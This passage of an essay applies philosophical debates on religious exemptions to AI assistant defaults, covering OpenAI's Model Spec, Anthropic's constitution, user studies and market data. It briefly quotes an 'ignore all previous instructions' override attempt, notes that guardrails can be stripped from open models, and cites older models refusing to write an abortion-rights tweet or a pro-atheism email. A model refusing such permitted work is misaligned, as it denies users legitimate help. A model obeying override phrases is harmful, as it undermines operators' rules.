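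A convergence theorist can accept the answer about abortion but deny that it covers exemptions, because the Catholic has only lost a vote, while the drafted Quaker in Vallier's example has to fight. The Quaker's situation is closer to the pharmacist's, except that he can't resign, and Hartley and Watson admit that their comparison is weak on this point.

Vallier can also exclude the mobster. As Hartley and Watson point out, he counts people as reasonable only to the extent that they reject repressing other reasonable points of view. He could therefore exclude those who want to dominate others and let everyone else object for their own reasons. The mobster example shows that liberals need a moral limit on whose objections count, but not that those objections have to rest on shared reasons.

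### Shared grounds for exempting believers

Hartley and Watson justify exemptions by appealing to freedom of conscience, a value that citizens of any faith or none can share. The claimant argues that the law leaves her less free to follow her conscience than other citizens are, and does not ask them to accept her convictions. Her claim is therefore about equality rather than integrity. Hartley and Watson think the real debates have largely taken this form. Some governments exempted Sikhs from motorcycle helmet laws because of religious freedom, while Ontario, at the time they wrote, refused because of safety. When the Amish asked not to pay Social Security taxes, their free exercise of religion had to be weighed against the welfare of dependent members of the community.

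The claimant's own beliefs still matter to the argument. In *Reply*, an answer to critics of her 2017 book *Liberalism's Religion*, Laborde defends the less demanding requirement that laws rest on accessible reasons. She considers freedom of religion such a reason, but thinks people need to hear from practitioners before they can tell what it covers. Outsiders may see peyote only as a drug until a member of the Native American Church explains what it means in worship. This helps to show that the shared reason applies, though perhaps only church members accept the whole explanation.

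Bespalov would reject even this. In his view, a person who says that God has spoken and her conscience requires her to obey has not explained why the law should accommodate her. He adds that people who argue from faith make non-negotiable claims about final values, and so fail to respect other citizens as equal lawmakers. Hartley and Watson can answer that their argument rests on equal freedom. A government can take into account that a Sikh regards the turban as a duty without deciding, or negotiating over, whether God imposed it.

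Hartley and Watson's shared ground for exemptions is equality, which also limits the exemptions they can allow. *Political liberalism and religious exemptions* (2018) rules out any exemption from a law needed to protect people's standing as free and equal citizens. Swan describes a case that could test this limit. Wedding photographers in Albuquerque refused to photograph a lesbian couple's wedding, and New Mexico's highest court ruled against them under the state's anti-discrimination law. If equal standing depends on that law, Hartley and Watson have to agree with the court. Vallier would first have to ask whether the photographers had sufficient reason to endorse the law, and they might not. Hartley and Watson don't reject every exemption from equality law, though. *Respect, Religion, and Feminism*, a critique of a later book by the pair, objects that they defend some religious ones.

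### Leiter's case against special treatment

Hartley and Watson agree with Brian Leiter, who argued in *Why Tolerate Religion?* (2013) that believers have no special claim on freedom of conscience. In *Reply to Five Critics of Why Tolerate Religion?* (2014), Leiter describes three features that he thinks distinguish religions. They make some categorical demands, which followers must obey whatever they want. Followers also hold some religious beliefs regardless of the evidence that science and common sense recognize. Religion also helps people come to terms with suffering and death.

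Leiter then looks for a moral argument that would protect people with such beliefs and nobody else. Rawls argued that people choosing principles for their society would not risk their freedom of conscience, but an atheist with firm moral convictions would have as much to lose as a believer. Mill's argument that free inquiry helps people find the truth applies to secular opinions too. *Religion and Insularity* (Eberle 2014) discusses a third argument from the book, that people's lives go worse when the state tells them what to believe and how to live. Secular citizens presumably resent this as much as religious ones do.

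The state could still favor religion if religion deserved esteem, which Leiter calls appraisal respect. He thinks it does not, because combining absolute demands with indifference to evidence can be harmful. He accepts that religion consoles people, but finds it speculative to claim that the comfort outweighs the harm and that people could not get it in a less harmful way. Eberle disputes the premise about evidence, denying that believers characteristically shield their convictions from scrutiny. He thinks there is a credible case for accommodating religious objectors, though not only them.

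If religion isn't special, the state can exempt both religious and secular objectors or neither, and Leiter mostly chooses neither. He allows exemptions only when they do not shift burdens or risks to other people, as they would if someone else had to go to war in an objector's place. He also fears that a general right to follow one's conscience would be legalized anarchy, and that courts could not check who was sincere. When critics found this severe, he explained that his rule covers only laws that really promote the general welfare. Conscription for an unjust war is wrong for everyone, so exempting a few objectors would not fix it. He would also tolerate some exemptions as political compromises, such as those that let churches discriminate in choosing their clergy, because refusing them might have very serious consequences.

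### Swan's case for protecting secular conscience

Swan agrees that religion isn't special but favors "leveling up", which means giving secular conscience the protection that religion has now. He cares less about how well the evidence supports a belief than about its place in the person's practical identity, meaning her sense of who she is and what she has reason to do. A moral conviction can have the same place in an atheist's life as a commandment has in a believer's.

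American law has sometimes treated secular moral objections like religious ones. In *Welsh v. United States* (1970), the Supreme Court sided with a man who objected to war on moral grounds, without requiring him to describe his objection as even vaguely religious. Swan also cites a 2015 case in which March for Life, a secular organization, won an exemption from the contraception mandate because of its ethical beliefs about when life begins.

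Swan thinks the fear of anarchy is exaggerated because he, like Vallier, separates conscientious objections from preferences about the law. He would apply the test in the Religious Freedom Restoration Act to everyone, so a secular objector would also have to show a substantial burden and could still be refused if the government had a compelling interest. This is a good answer to the worry about anarchy but a weaker one to Leiter's complaint about burdens, because letting more people avoid military service may leave more of the fighting to everyone else.

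### What makes conscience worth protecting?

Boucher and Laborde question the category of conscience that Leiter relies on. They argue that he uses "insulated from evidence" in two senses. Sometimes it describes people who ignore evidence, which fits fanatics of every sort, including communists who won't examine the evidence against Marxism. Elsewhere it describes beliefs that evidence can't settle, which would include the Quaker's pacifism but also a secular pacifist's, since no experiment can show that killing is always wrong.

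Leiter conceded the ambiguity and said he had meant the believer's attitude. A fanatical defender of the theory of gravity still wouldn't count as religious, because the theory demands nothing of him and offers no comfort about death. Leiter also accepted that people who organized their lives around the secular ethics of the philosopher Ronald Dworkin might qualify as religious, and would then deserve the same legal concern as Catholics.

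This rescues his definition but does not explain why the state should respect conscience at all. A secular conscience can also make absolute demands based on beliefs that nobody can test. Boucher and Laborde ask whether it deserves toleration because of those demands, because it is central to people's identities, because people are happier when they can live by it, or for some other reason. Each answer would protect a different group of people.

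Boucher and Laborde also doubt that a theory of toleration can show when exemptions are due. Toleration, as John Locke defended it, forbids a state to suppress a practice out of disapproval. An exemption excuses someone from a law that has a neutral purpose, such as safety, and Locke thought that private judgment excused nobody from such laws. They find arguments from fairness and equality more promising. They add that Leiter's rule against shifting burdens is based on the assumption that existing laws distribute burdens fairly. Leiter denies assuming this, since he thinks a law has to be fair to promote the general welfare. He also defends the word "toleration", because a Sikh boy who asks to bring a kirpan, a ceremonial dagger, to school is asking officials to put up with something they otherwise disapprove of. The word fits, but it is unclear whether arguments against persecution also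 show that a school should relax a neutral ban on knives.

### Laborde's answer: integrity

Laborde later answered the question she and Boucher had put to Leiter. In *Liberalism's Religion*, she argues that the law should protect commitments on which a person's integrity depends. Bou-Habib, in *The Integrity of Religious Believers*, illustrates her view with two people who object to an autopsy. An Orthodox Jew believes that he has a duty not to let anyone desecrate his body, whatever he prefers, while a bodybuilder thinks he ought to preserve his body only because he cares about it. Laborde protects commitments that people regard as binding whatever their preferences, and an atheist can have them too. Like Swan, she wants to raise the standing of secular commitments without downgrading religion, as The Common Reader's *Religion, Politics, and the Claims of Conscientious Integrity* observes.

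Laborde's test of sincerity depends on how the claimant understands his own religion, even if its leaders disagree. The commitment can't be a whim or an unreflective prejudice, and it can't be peripheral to his life. Some practices, such as infant sacrifice, are too abhorrent to qualify however sincere the claimant is. Others, such as a church's allowing only men to lead it, are what she calls "morally ambivalent", meaning that at least one reasonable conception of liberal justice would permit them. She argues that a liberal state may grant exemptions for such practices, not that it must. Vallier goes further, concluding that the state may not enforce a law against anyone with a defeater.

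Bou-Habib agrees that integrity can justify exemptions but thinks Laborde recognizes it in too many people. On her account, a man who believes he must sacrifice an infant has his integrity at stake, although the child's life easily outweighs it. Bou-Habib imagines that the man presses a button to electrocute the infant and the machine fails. Nobody is harmed and the man has followed his conviction, but it would be odd to see anything good in that. Bou-Habib would therefore recognize integrity only in someone who has tried in good faith to meet the most basic demands of justice. He admits that courts might grant the same exemptions under either account, but under his, a court would not have to tell the man that his wish had some value.

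### Three users who want the same change

The Muslim user in the finance request wants advice that leaves out interest-bearing loans. A second user might want the same thing on secular grounds, because he believes that charging interest exploits people who need money and that paying it would help sustain the practice. A third user just dislikes loans. Assume for now that the company must justify its default to them as a state must justify a law, and that it makes exceptions only for people who qualify. The table shows who could ask for an exemption under each view, but not who would get one.

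| View | Muslim user | Secular ethical user | User who dislikes loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious Freedom Restoration Act, if it applied | Yes | Usually not | No |
| Vallier | Yes | Yes | Not for mere dislike |
| Hartley and Watson | Yes, citing freedom of conscience | Yes, citing freedom of conscience | No |
| Leiter | Only if it burdens nobody else | Only if it burdens nobody else | No claim of conscience |
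| Swan | Yes | Yes | No |
| Laborde | Yes | Yes | No |

All five theories give the Muslim and the secular critic of interest the same answer, but for different reasons. Vallier looks at what each man believes about interest and how much it matters to him. If the secular user decided that paying interest was a lesser evil than renting for another ten years, he would have no defeater, even if the Muslim did. Hartley and Watson would not let the company rely on either man's view of interest. Its reason would have to be that both men should be equally free to follow their consciences, which it could also give to a customer who sees nothing wrong with a mortgage.

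Leiter would ask how an exemption affects a spouse who shares the household budget. If she would pay more because the assistant left out the cheapest loan, he might refuse both men an exemption. A single man with no dependents would have a better chance of getting one, whatever his religion.

Laborde would treat the two men alike as far as integrity is concerned, provided that avoiding interest is a serious commitment in each man's life. But she thinks the word "religion" covers several concerns, including conscience, cultural identity and vulnerability to discrimination. She gives minority religions a stronger claim to exemptions than majority ones because they are more exposed to discrimination. In a country where Muslims are a minority, the Muslim user could appeal to this vulnerability as well as to his conscience, while the secular user may have only his conscience.

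The user who dislikes loans is harder to exclude than the table suggests. If he explains that debt keeps him awake, others can follow his reasoning, so his reason may well be intelligible in Vallier's sense. It would probably still be too weak to defeat the default, since he can easily skip the paragraph about loans. Strength of feeling doesn't settle who should get an exemption either, since, as Eberle notes, a fanatical soccer supporter may care more about his team than a nominal churchgoer cares about church.

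Suppose, though, that this user has built his life around owing nobody anything. He chose his job and his home to stay out of debt, and he thinks of himself as a man who pays his own way. He doesn't believe that borrowing is wrong, so for Laborde he resembles the bodybuilder and does not qualify. Swan would have more trouble excluding him. Swan separates conscience from preference, but he says conscience matters because of its role in a person's practical identity, and thrift has that role here. To exclude this user, Swan would need to add that the person must also regard the commitment as a duty. Boucher and Laborde consider, as one answer, that conscience deserves protection because people are happier when they can live by it. If so, a man whom debt makes miserable has a claim of the same kind as the other two.

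## What can users change in AI systems now, and what do religious users want changed?

Under the published rules of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, the Muslim, the secular critic of interest and the man who dislikes debt can all get financial advice without loans by asking for it, without giving a reason. The earlier comparison of these three users assumed instead that a company makes exceptions only for people who qualify. OpenAI also fixes some behaviors for everyone, and a religious objection does not change them. Most of what a religious user can change today is therefore a general option, like the shop rule that lets any employee trade a Saturday shift.

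### OpenAI's five levels of authority

In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a long public document on how the company's models should behave, every rule has one of five levels of authority. If two instructions conflict, the assistant should follow the one with the higher level. Operators, whom OpenAI calls developers, rank above users. The version of October 27, 2025 has these levels:

| Level | Who can change the behavior | Example |
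|---|---|---|
| Root | Nobody | No hateful content about a protected group |
| System | Only OpenAI | No erotica outside artistic, scientific and similar contexts |
| Developer | Operators | A math tutor gives hints instead of answers |
| User | Operators and users, by explicit instruction | No side taken on moral questions |
| Guideline | Operators and users, even by implication | No swearing |

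In OpenAI's tutoring example, a pupil tells the math tutor to ignore all previous instructions and solve the problem. The tutor should keep giving hints, because the operator outranks the pupil. OpenAI gives operators this much power partly because it expects operators who restrict their users too heavily to be "less competitive in an open market".

Operators and users can't change either root or system rules. OpenAI keeps a separate system level so that it can vary some rules by product or by a user's age. The two levels ranked equally until September 2025, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. OpenAI has revised the Model Spec at least twice since October 2025, most recently on August 18, 2026, but lists no change to the levels. Both revisions mainly concern teenagers. The August revision also clarifies how an assistant should handle false or unsupported premises, which could affect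 a user whose question assumes a disputed religious claim is true.

An assistant may depart from a guideline-level default because of context alone. A user who asks it to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly permitted swearing, and a user who has mentioned that he eats halal food might get a dinner menu without pork. Truthfulness and objectivity are user-level defaults, which the assistant should change only when asked, so it should not adjust its account of Islamic history because it has inferred that he is Muslim. OpenAI writes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that such defaults "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". This protects him from an assistant that guesses what he wants to hear, but he has to find out for himself which defaults he needs to change.

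OpenAI says it leaves so much open because training models to decide which instructions to obey by the company's own view of what is good for society would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". It accepts that it cannot avoid value judgments altogether, since people disagree about what makes an assistant helpful and safe, and greater intelligence would not settle the matter. Someone still has to choose the defaults, and most users will probably never change them.

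### What the rules say about religion and contested values

By default, an assistant that follows OpenAI's Model Spec should favor the position with the strongest scientific support on factual questions. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, the default is to describe the relevant laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a side. OpenAI makes an exception for fundamental violations of human rights, so the assistant should state plainly that slavery is wrong.

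These defaults affect some religious users differently from others. The assistant will include a Catholic's opposition to euthanasia among the views it describes, but it will tell a creationist who asks about the age of the earth that the evidence is against him. OpenAI tells the assistant not to condemn such beliefs wholesale or try to talk people out of them, but it does not ask it to be neutral about the evidence.

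OpenAI mentions religion directly in a few places. When the assistant describes a less mainstream religious tradition, it should give the cultural context and treat the group with respect. OpenAI's example is a question about the jirga, a council of elders in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan. The assistant should explain why communities value these councils and mention the criticism of some of their rulings, without adding that modern courts should replace them. OpenAI's rule against hateful content also lists religion as a protected characteristic. If a user asks for reasons to put Christians in camps, the assistant should refuse, but it can offer to discuss religion's role in public life.

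Both users and operators may change the assistant's objective default "to match preferred viewpoints". A Catholic publisher could run an assistant that answers moral questions from a Catholic standpoint, and a Catholic user could ask for the same. Neither would face a sincerity test, since OpenAI tells the assistant never to ask about a user's intentions to decide whether to comply.

OpenAI promises that customization in ChatGPT and its other consumer products will never override anything above the guideline level, which would include objectivity. OpenAI probably doesn't mean to stop the Catholic user from getting Catholic answers in ChatGPT, though the promise would do so if read literally. In 2026 OpenAI described the commitment as a promise not to use its own hidden instructions to compromise objectivity in ChatGPT. The Model Spec also warns against letting third parties introduce biases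 or omissions there. Both statements restrict what others may do to a user's answers, without preventing her from choosing a viewpoint for herself.

Some fixed rules limit religious advocacy. One of OpenAI's root rules forbids content designed to manipulate the political views of particular people or demographic groups. A church group that opposes abortion can therefore ask for a general argument for restricting it, but not for a letter that targets 32-year-old Black men, which is one of OpenAI's examples. The rule would also stop a campaign for abortion rights from asking for content that targets Catholic women.

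OpenAI treats teenage users differently from adults. According to its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI automatically moves anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17, or whom its system estimates to be under 18, to a version with stronger protections and more controls for parents. The rules for teenagers, which OpenAI announced in December 2025, call for extra care with subjects such as self-harm, romantic role-play and dangerous activities. Unlike a religious exemption, this arrangement adds restrictions and depends on age rather than conviction. Still, it shows that OpenAI is willing to sort users into groups when it considers the reason strong enough.

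### Anthropic's reliance on judgment

Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the 2023 version was a list of principles from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. The new version includes some hard constraints, such as never giving meaningful help with a bioweapons attack. During training, Claude uses the constitution to criticize and revise its own answers.

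Anthropic mainly gives Claude heuristics, rather than a ranking of rules, for weighing helpfulness to the company, operators and users against other values. It can also issue guidelines on specific matters, including medical advice. Anthropic wants Claude to put those guidelines ahead of helpfulness in general, but says they must never conflict with the constitution. For the Jehovah's Witness who wants to discuss only alternatives to transfusion, the guidelines on medical advice could therefore matter more than any general principle.

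In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany welcomes the constitution's detail and openness. He also notes that many parts are broad principles rather than clear rules, and that Anthropic's own interests generally take precedence over those of operators and users. Unlike the claimant in *Sherbert*, a religious user whose interests are overridden in this way has no separate court to turn to.

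The two companies' methods resemble the two American approaches to exemptions. OpenAI's root rules apply whatever a person's reasons, as Oregon's drug law did in *Smith*. Anthropic leaves more to case-by-case judgment, as South Carolina did when it asked whether a person had good cause to refuse work. Anthropic's approach makes a believer's reasons more likely to affect the outcome, but the outcome is harder to predict.

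### How far instructions change the answers

A user who has permission to change a default may still find that the model does not apply the change, because models may not behave as their makers' rules require. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec. Training can lag behind a revision or accidentally teach the wrong behavior, and it can never cover every situation. OpenAI has published a set of test scenarios to measure how well its models follow the spec, and reports that compliance has improved over time.

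Park (2026), of the Bank for International Settlements, examines in *Behavioural feasible set* how far organizations can change a commercial model's recommendations. Park distinguishes three levels of control. The developer sets the model's values in training, the organization writes instructions, and the user phrases the questions. Better instructions can change the answer only within limits set by training.

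The argument has a simple mathematical form. Suppose a model must recommend one of two options, and chooses B with probability *p* when the question is worded neutrally. Park measures how far new wording moves the model from this starting point by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Training leaves the model a limited budget for such movement. For the other option to become the more likely recommendation, the budget must be at least

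½ ln [1 / (4*p*(1 − *p*))].

If the model recommends B 90 percent of the time, the required budget is about 0.51. It rises to 1.61 at 99 percent and 2.76 at 99.9 percent. A default is therefore much harder to reverse when the model almost always follows it than when it only tends to.

Park then gave 20 business decisions to four models: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, and Meta's Llama before and after the training that instills a company's values. The decisions involved issues such as physical safety, honesty and autonomy. After this training, Llama was much less able to change its recommendation when the context gave legitimate reasons to, and GPT and Claude were about as rigid or more so. In a separate task, the models ranked the groups with a stake in a decision. Training changed whose interests Llama put first, but did not make it neutral between the groups.

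The evidence is strongest for Llama, because Park could compare the same model before and after training. The rigidity of GPT and Claude might have other causes. None of this work tested religious instructions, and asking an assistant to leave out loans is a simpler request than asking it to reverse a recommendation. A religious school or publisher that wants different moral advice has more reason to worry. It could avoid the problem by running and retraining an open model, but that takes skill and money that many congregations lack.

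### What believers want from AI

Some believers already use AI made for them. Chowon, a South Korean service popular with Christians, responds to users' religious concerns with personalized Bible verses or AI-written interpretations. A Christian could ask a general assistant for much the same thing, but with Chowon she doesn't have to explain her faith each time. She also relies on its makers' choice of verses and readings. Chowon is closer to the kosher kitchen in the hospital example than to an exemption.

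Kwon, Yoo and colleagues (2026) studied what Korean Christians want from AI for prayer in *Value-Sensitive AI for Prayer*, which mentions Chowon as background. Eight people kept a diary of their prayers for two weeks and gave interviews before and after. The researchers identified four values from the diaries and interviews: authenticity, self-improvement, serenity and community. They then designed four imaginary AI prayer aids and showed storyboards of them to 21 Korean Christians.

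Authenticity mattered most to participants, and for many it meant a genuine connection to God. They often felt that AI's mere presence made prayer less authentic, especially when the AI led too much. Kwon and colleagues conclude that designers should sometimes accept that people do not want AI at all. Participants also differed. One found that typing in prayers by hand helped with reflection, while another found it tedious.

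Some of these believers thus wanted AI to do less, rather than give different answers. They may not want an assistant to offer to write a prayer, however orthodox the prayer is. This burden seems light because users can already ignore the offer or tell the assistant to stop making it, but it would be heavier if their church required everyone to use an AI prayer aid. The participants were reacting to drawings of products that did not exist, so the study cannot show how much current defaults burden believers. Kwon and colleagues were exploring possible designs and do not present the results as typical even of Korean Christians.

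A company that wanted to serve believers would also need people who understood believers' requests. In *Bringing Religious Values Into Design*, Conwill, Levis Scheirer and colleagues (2026) ask whether a Christian engineer at Anthropic could interpret a Sikh principle well enough to build it into an AI system. They studied a similar question with eight theologians and eight software engineers. The theologians all had doctorates and specialized in Catholic Social Teaching, the Church's doctrine on human dignity and the good of society. The engineers had no strong religious affiliation and knew little or nothing about the doctrine.

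Each participant considered six Catholic principles, among them solidarity and care for God's creation. For each principle, they chose suitable designs from a list of features for social media and AI systems and explained their choices. The engineers and theologians often answered alike. Where they differed, the theologians saw more in the principle, though the engineers had not exactly misunderstood it.

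This is encouraging for companies whose staff do not share their users' faiths, but those companies would face a harder task. Earlier researchers had derived the features on the list from Catholic Social Teaching, so the engineers had already been given suitable answers. The principles are also broad enough for a sympathetic outsider to understand, whereas compliance with a rule about food, interest or blood can depend on a detail that outsiders would think trivial. The study compared experts on a doctrine with experts on software, and ordinary Catholics might want something different from either group.

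AI companies have also been talking to religious leaders. Conwill and colleagues report that Anthropic has met Protestant leaders, and that Anthropic and OpenAI both took part in a roundtable with Hindu, Sikh, Baha'i, Greek Orthodox and Latter-day Saint leaders. The roundtable aimed to find universal ethical standards, which is closer to the consensus view than to Vallier's. Shared standards may improve the defaults for everyone, but they offer little to a believer whose objection no other tradition shares.

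*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) surveyed a representative sample of 500 Americans before either company had published its current rules. Participants considered three deliberately divisive questions that someone might ask an AI model, including a request for advice about abortion. A chatbot interviewed each participant about what the model should attend to in its reply, and wrote up the answer as a "values card". Participants then compared pairs of cards and chose the wiser one for that situation. The researchers combined these choices into a ranking that a company could use to train a model.

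Most participants (89.1 percent) felt that the process represented them well, and 89 percent thought the final result was fair even if their own value had not come out on top. These figures are high for such divisive questions, but about one person in nine did not agree with each statement, and Vallier's principle requires a justification to each person. If the dissatisfied participants were mostly members of small or strict religious groups, the process would have failed the people who most need exemptions.

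The method may also filter out what is distinctive about their objections. Klingefjord and colleagues separate values from rules, and class "Follow the word of the religious leader" as a rule. Under the corresponding values, the model helps the person find someone wiser and more experienced, or see her life through the eyes of someone older. A secular participant can easily agree with that, which helps explain why the process produces so much agreement. But these values leave out the leader's authority. A Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood is obeying a command, and an assistant that followed a value about learning from one's elders could still recommend a transfusion.

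Other researchers are testing the models themselves. According to Conwill and colleagues, some are developing benchmarks, or standard tests, that draw on religious traditions, and others have asked religious experts to probe models for harmful answers. These tests can detect a model that misstates a doctrine or describes one faith less fairly than another, but they are a poor measure of how much a model's defaults burden believers. A model could explain the Islamic ban on interest perfectly and still list a mortgage as its first suggestion, or explain the ban badly but leave out every loan when asked. To measure the burden, researchers would have to find out what believers gave up because of a default and whether a simple instruction would have prevented the loss.

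### The four requests under current rules

OpenAI's rules clearly allow the finance request, whatever the user's reason for making it. The choice of products to compare is an ordinary default that no root or system rule protects. OpenAI wants the assistant to push back politely when a request seems to work against the user, so it may point out that avoiding interest could cost him more, but it should respect his decision. In ChatGPT he can save the preference as a custom instruction so that he does not have to repeat it.

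The adult Jehovah's Witness can probably get most of what he wants. He already knows that doctors would recommend transfusion, so the assistant would not be deceiving him if it discussed only the alternatives at his request. But under a root rule, the assistant must try to prevent imminent physical harm, and OpenAI also promises ChatGPT users easy access to safety-critical information. The assistant could therefore help him plan an operation but still give him an unwanted warning if he wrote that he was bleeding heavily.

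The rules are less clear about his child. OpenAI tells the assistant to consider third parties when it interprets instructions, and the rule on imminent harm covers anyone in danger, not only the user. But surgery planned for next month is hardly imminent, and the parent may only want to know what to ask the surgeon. The assistant could discuss alternatives without hiding the benefits of transfusion. An instruction to leave out transfusion would be harder to justify, but the Model Spec has no specific rule for parents who refuse a child's treatment for religious reasons.

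The school may bar its AI tutor from discussing evolution and sexuality. By default, OpenAI treats no topic as off limits, but this is a guideline, so operators can change it. In another of OpenAI's examples, the assistant in a recipe app declines to discuss sports and offers to help with cooking. A tutor that refers a pupil's questions about evolution to her teacher would be doing much the same thing.

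How the school builds its service determines whether the tutor may answer a biology question as though the theory of evolution did not exist. If the school customizes the consumer version of ChatGPT, OpenAI's rule against omissions that could "undermine users' ability to form informed opinions" should prevent such an answer. OpenAI encourages other operators, including organizations with their own ChatGPT subscriptions, to follow the same principles but does not require them to. Honesty is a user-level default, so an operator can override it. In one of OpenAI's examples, an operator has told a bot to conceal which model it runs on, and the bot should comply. However, OpenAI warns that using a model to mislead people may violate its separate usage policies, so the school would be taking a risk.

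OpenAI is stricter about omissions required by governments than about viewpoint changes made by operators. If local law goes beyond the Model Spec and forces the assistant to leave something out, the assistant must say so in every affected answer and explain why. When an operator changes the assistant's viewpoint, OpenAI accepts that users may not know. It relies partly on competition to restrain operators, but a pupil who dislikes her school's tutoring software usually cannot switch schools to avoid it.

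Under OpenAI's rules, the assistant should refuse the condemnation request if it targets a protected group, such as members of another religion, regardless of the user's religious duty. OpenAI states that its rules on restricted and sensitive content have no "good cause" exception. The South Carolina law in *Sherbert* used the same phrase to allow for individual reasons. In OpenAI's examples, the assistant should refuse to write "no white people" in an advertisement for a roommate but agree to write "no parents". It might therefore write tracts against moneylenders but not against Hindus.

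The user can also ask for an argument against a religion's doctrines, as long as it does not demean its followers, or write the tract himself and ask the assistant to translate it or correct the grammar. OpenAI lets the assistant rework sensitive text that a user supplies, provided it adds nothing forbidden, because the user already has the text. OpenAI lists its rule on hateful content among those on sensitive content, so it seems the assistant could edit a hateful tract that it would refuse to write.

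## Does Vallier's argument apply to the defaults of an AI company?

OpenAI lets the Muslim user keep interest-bearing loans out of his financial advice, but it could withdraw that option at any time. If Vallier's argument applies to AI defaults, OpenAI would then have to justify the change to him by his own standards or exempt him from it. Otherwise, he could complain only as a customer who had lost a useful feature.

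Part of Vallier's argument applies easily to an AI company, because other people can follow the user's reasoning about interest whether he is objecting to a law or to a chatbot. But Vallier assumes the rule-maker is a state, which has to justify itself because it forces people to do things. An AI company may not be forcing its users to do anything, and it has some liberty to decide what its product says.

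### Can a default coerce anyone?

In the essay that opened the Cato Unbound exchange, Vallier wrote that for true liberalism, "religion is not the problem; coercion is the problem." OpenAI can do little more to a user who ignores its advice than close his account. When its assistant declines to write a tract, the company seems much like an employer who drops contraception coverage, and Vallier does not count that as coercion.

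Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, use a broader idea of coercion that covers any power to restrict other people's freedom to act as they wish. Suppose an AI assistant refuses to buy meat for its user because of the values its developers gave it. If anyone is coercing the user, it is the developers, acting through the assistant. Steingrüber and Baum compare this to an abusive partner who limits what someone can do with her bank account.

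They conclude that even under this broader definition, the developers do not coerce a user who can easily buy the meat himself or through another assistant. He is no worse off than a shopper whose local supermarket sells only vegan food. The developers would coerce him if their assistant had become the standard way to shop, so that he could get meat only with great difficulty.

Vallier recommends school choice as an answer to coercion in education. According to Public Discourse, he argues that many parents have defeaters for the present system of public schooling, and he proposes tax breaks or vouchers so that they can send their children to schools they approve of. By the same reasoning, being able to switch chatbots should answer a user's objection to one company's defaults. But the vouchers are an important part of his proposal, because alternatives don't free people from coercion if they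 can't afford them.

By this standard, OpenAI would not coerce the Muslim user even if it refused to leave out loans, since he could search the web or visit an Islamic bank. That would change if the only lender in town took applications only through an assistant that offered no loans without interest. The Jehovah's Witness can discuss alternatives to transfusion with his surgeon, unless his hospital makes every patient plan surgery through its own assistant. The user who wants tracts against a group could write them himself even if one company owned every chatbot.

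### How easy is it to leave?

The market offers several alternatives, but one company dominates it. At the end of May 2026, ChatGPT had 46 percent of the market by number of users, Google's Gemini 27.7 percent and Anthropic's Claude 10.3 percent, according to figures from the analytics firm Sensor Tower reported by The American Bazaar. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports an estimate that ChatGPT had more than 81 percent of the 76 billion sessions on six chatbots that September, and that no rival reached 10 percent. The two estimates are compatible if many people have tried a second chatbot but still use ChatGPT for most tasks.

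A dominant chatbot is still not the standard way to shop, borrow or plan an operation. The OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* estimates that in January 2026 an average of 28 percent of people across the countries it covers used the website of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, up from about 18 percent a year earlier. The true share is higher because the estimate omits people who use only the phone apps. Even so, most people seem to manage without a chatbot, although Singapore, where the estimate is 63 percent, is closer to the point where not using one might be a disadvantage.

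Users sometimes leave a company because of its values. After OpenAI made an agreement with the US military, American uninstalls of ChatGPT peaked at roughly 200 percent above average in the week of March 9 to 15, according to Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026* (2026). Many of these users appeared to switch to Claude, whose maker had declined a partnership with the Pentagon. In ordinary times, habit matters more than values, though users who stay out of habit are still free to leave. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) found that people who downloaded a second chatbot usually spent more time with their first afterward. The exception was ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude, but they cut their time in ChatGPT by only 13.5 percent.

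Leaving is less useful if every assistant has the same default. *FaithfulBench* (Kadous, Olsen and colleagues, 2026) tested models from five companies on 555 personal dilemmas drawn from seven religious traditions and a secular one. AI judges scored the advice from −1 (it ran against the user's own tradition) to +1 (a wise companion from that tradition would endorse it). When the user did not mention a faith, every model failed some believers. The models tended to treat religious rulings as options and guilt as something to relieve. A Muslim who left ChatGPT because of such advice would probably get more of it from a competitor. Steingrüber and Baum anticipate this problem and want safeguards against both monopolies and AI systems with values that are too alike.

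A believer can, however, correct much of this default without leaving. When the researchers added one line saying that the user was a practicing Muslim who wanted to live by his faith, the average score for Sunni Islam rose by half a point. One of the two judges was also one of the five models tested, which could have biased the scores, but the other judge ranked the models in the same order.

A believer who finds every commercial assistant unacceptable can use an open-weight model, which anyone may download and modify. Epoch AI estimated in May that the best of these had trailed the best closed models by about four months on average since January 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists gaps of six or seven months on later tests of hacking and visual reasoning, and *How far behind are open models?* finds gaps of eight to ten months on tests with private questions. These gaps would matter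 little to someone who wants advice on paying for a car.

Hardware is a greater obstacle. One leading open-weight model, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Tunguz (2026). Even at half a byte per parameter, it would need 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. A congregation would have to choose a smaller model or pay someone to host a large one. Open models are also an option for the user who wants tracts, because people can remove the models' guardrails, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

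So the premise about coercion fails at present for most adults who choose their own assistant. It is more plausible when an employer, hospital or school chose the assistant and the person using it can't easily go elsewhere.

### Power without force

Gaus extends the principle to moral demands, so a default that coerces nobody might still need justification, because an AI system could conceivably make such demands on its company's behalf. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how chatbots refuse, includes two examples from older models. Meta's Llama 2 refused to write a tweet in favor of legal abortion and reminded the user that the subject involves people's rights and dignity. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku refused to write an email encouraging atheism and explained that its role was to inform people, not to persuade them.

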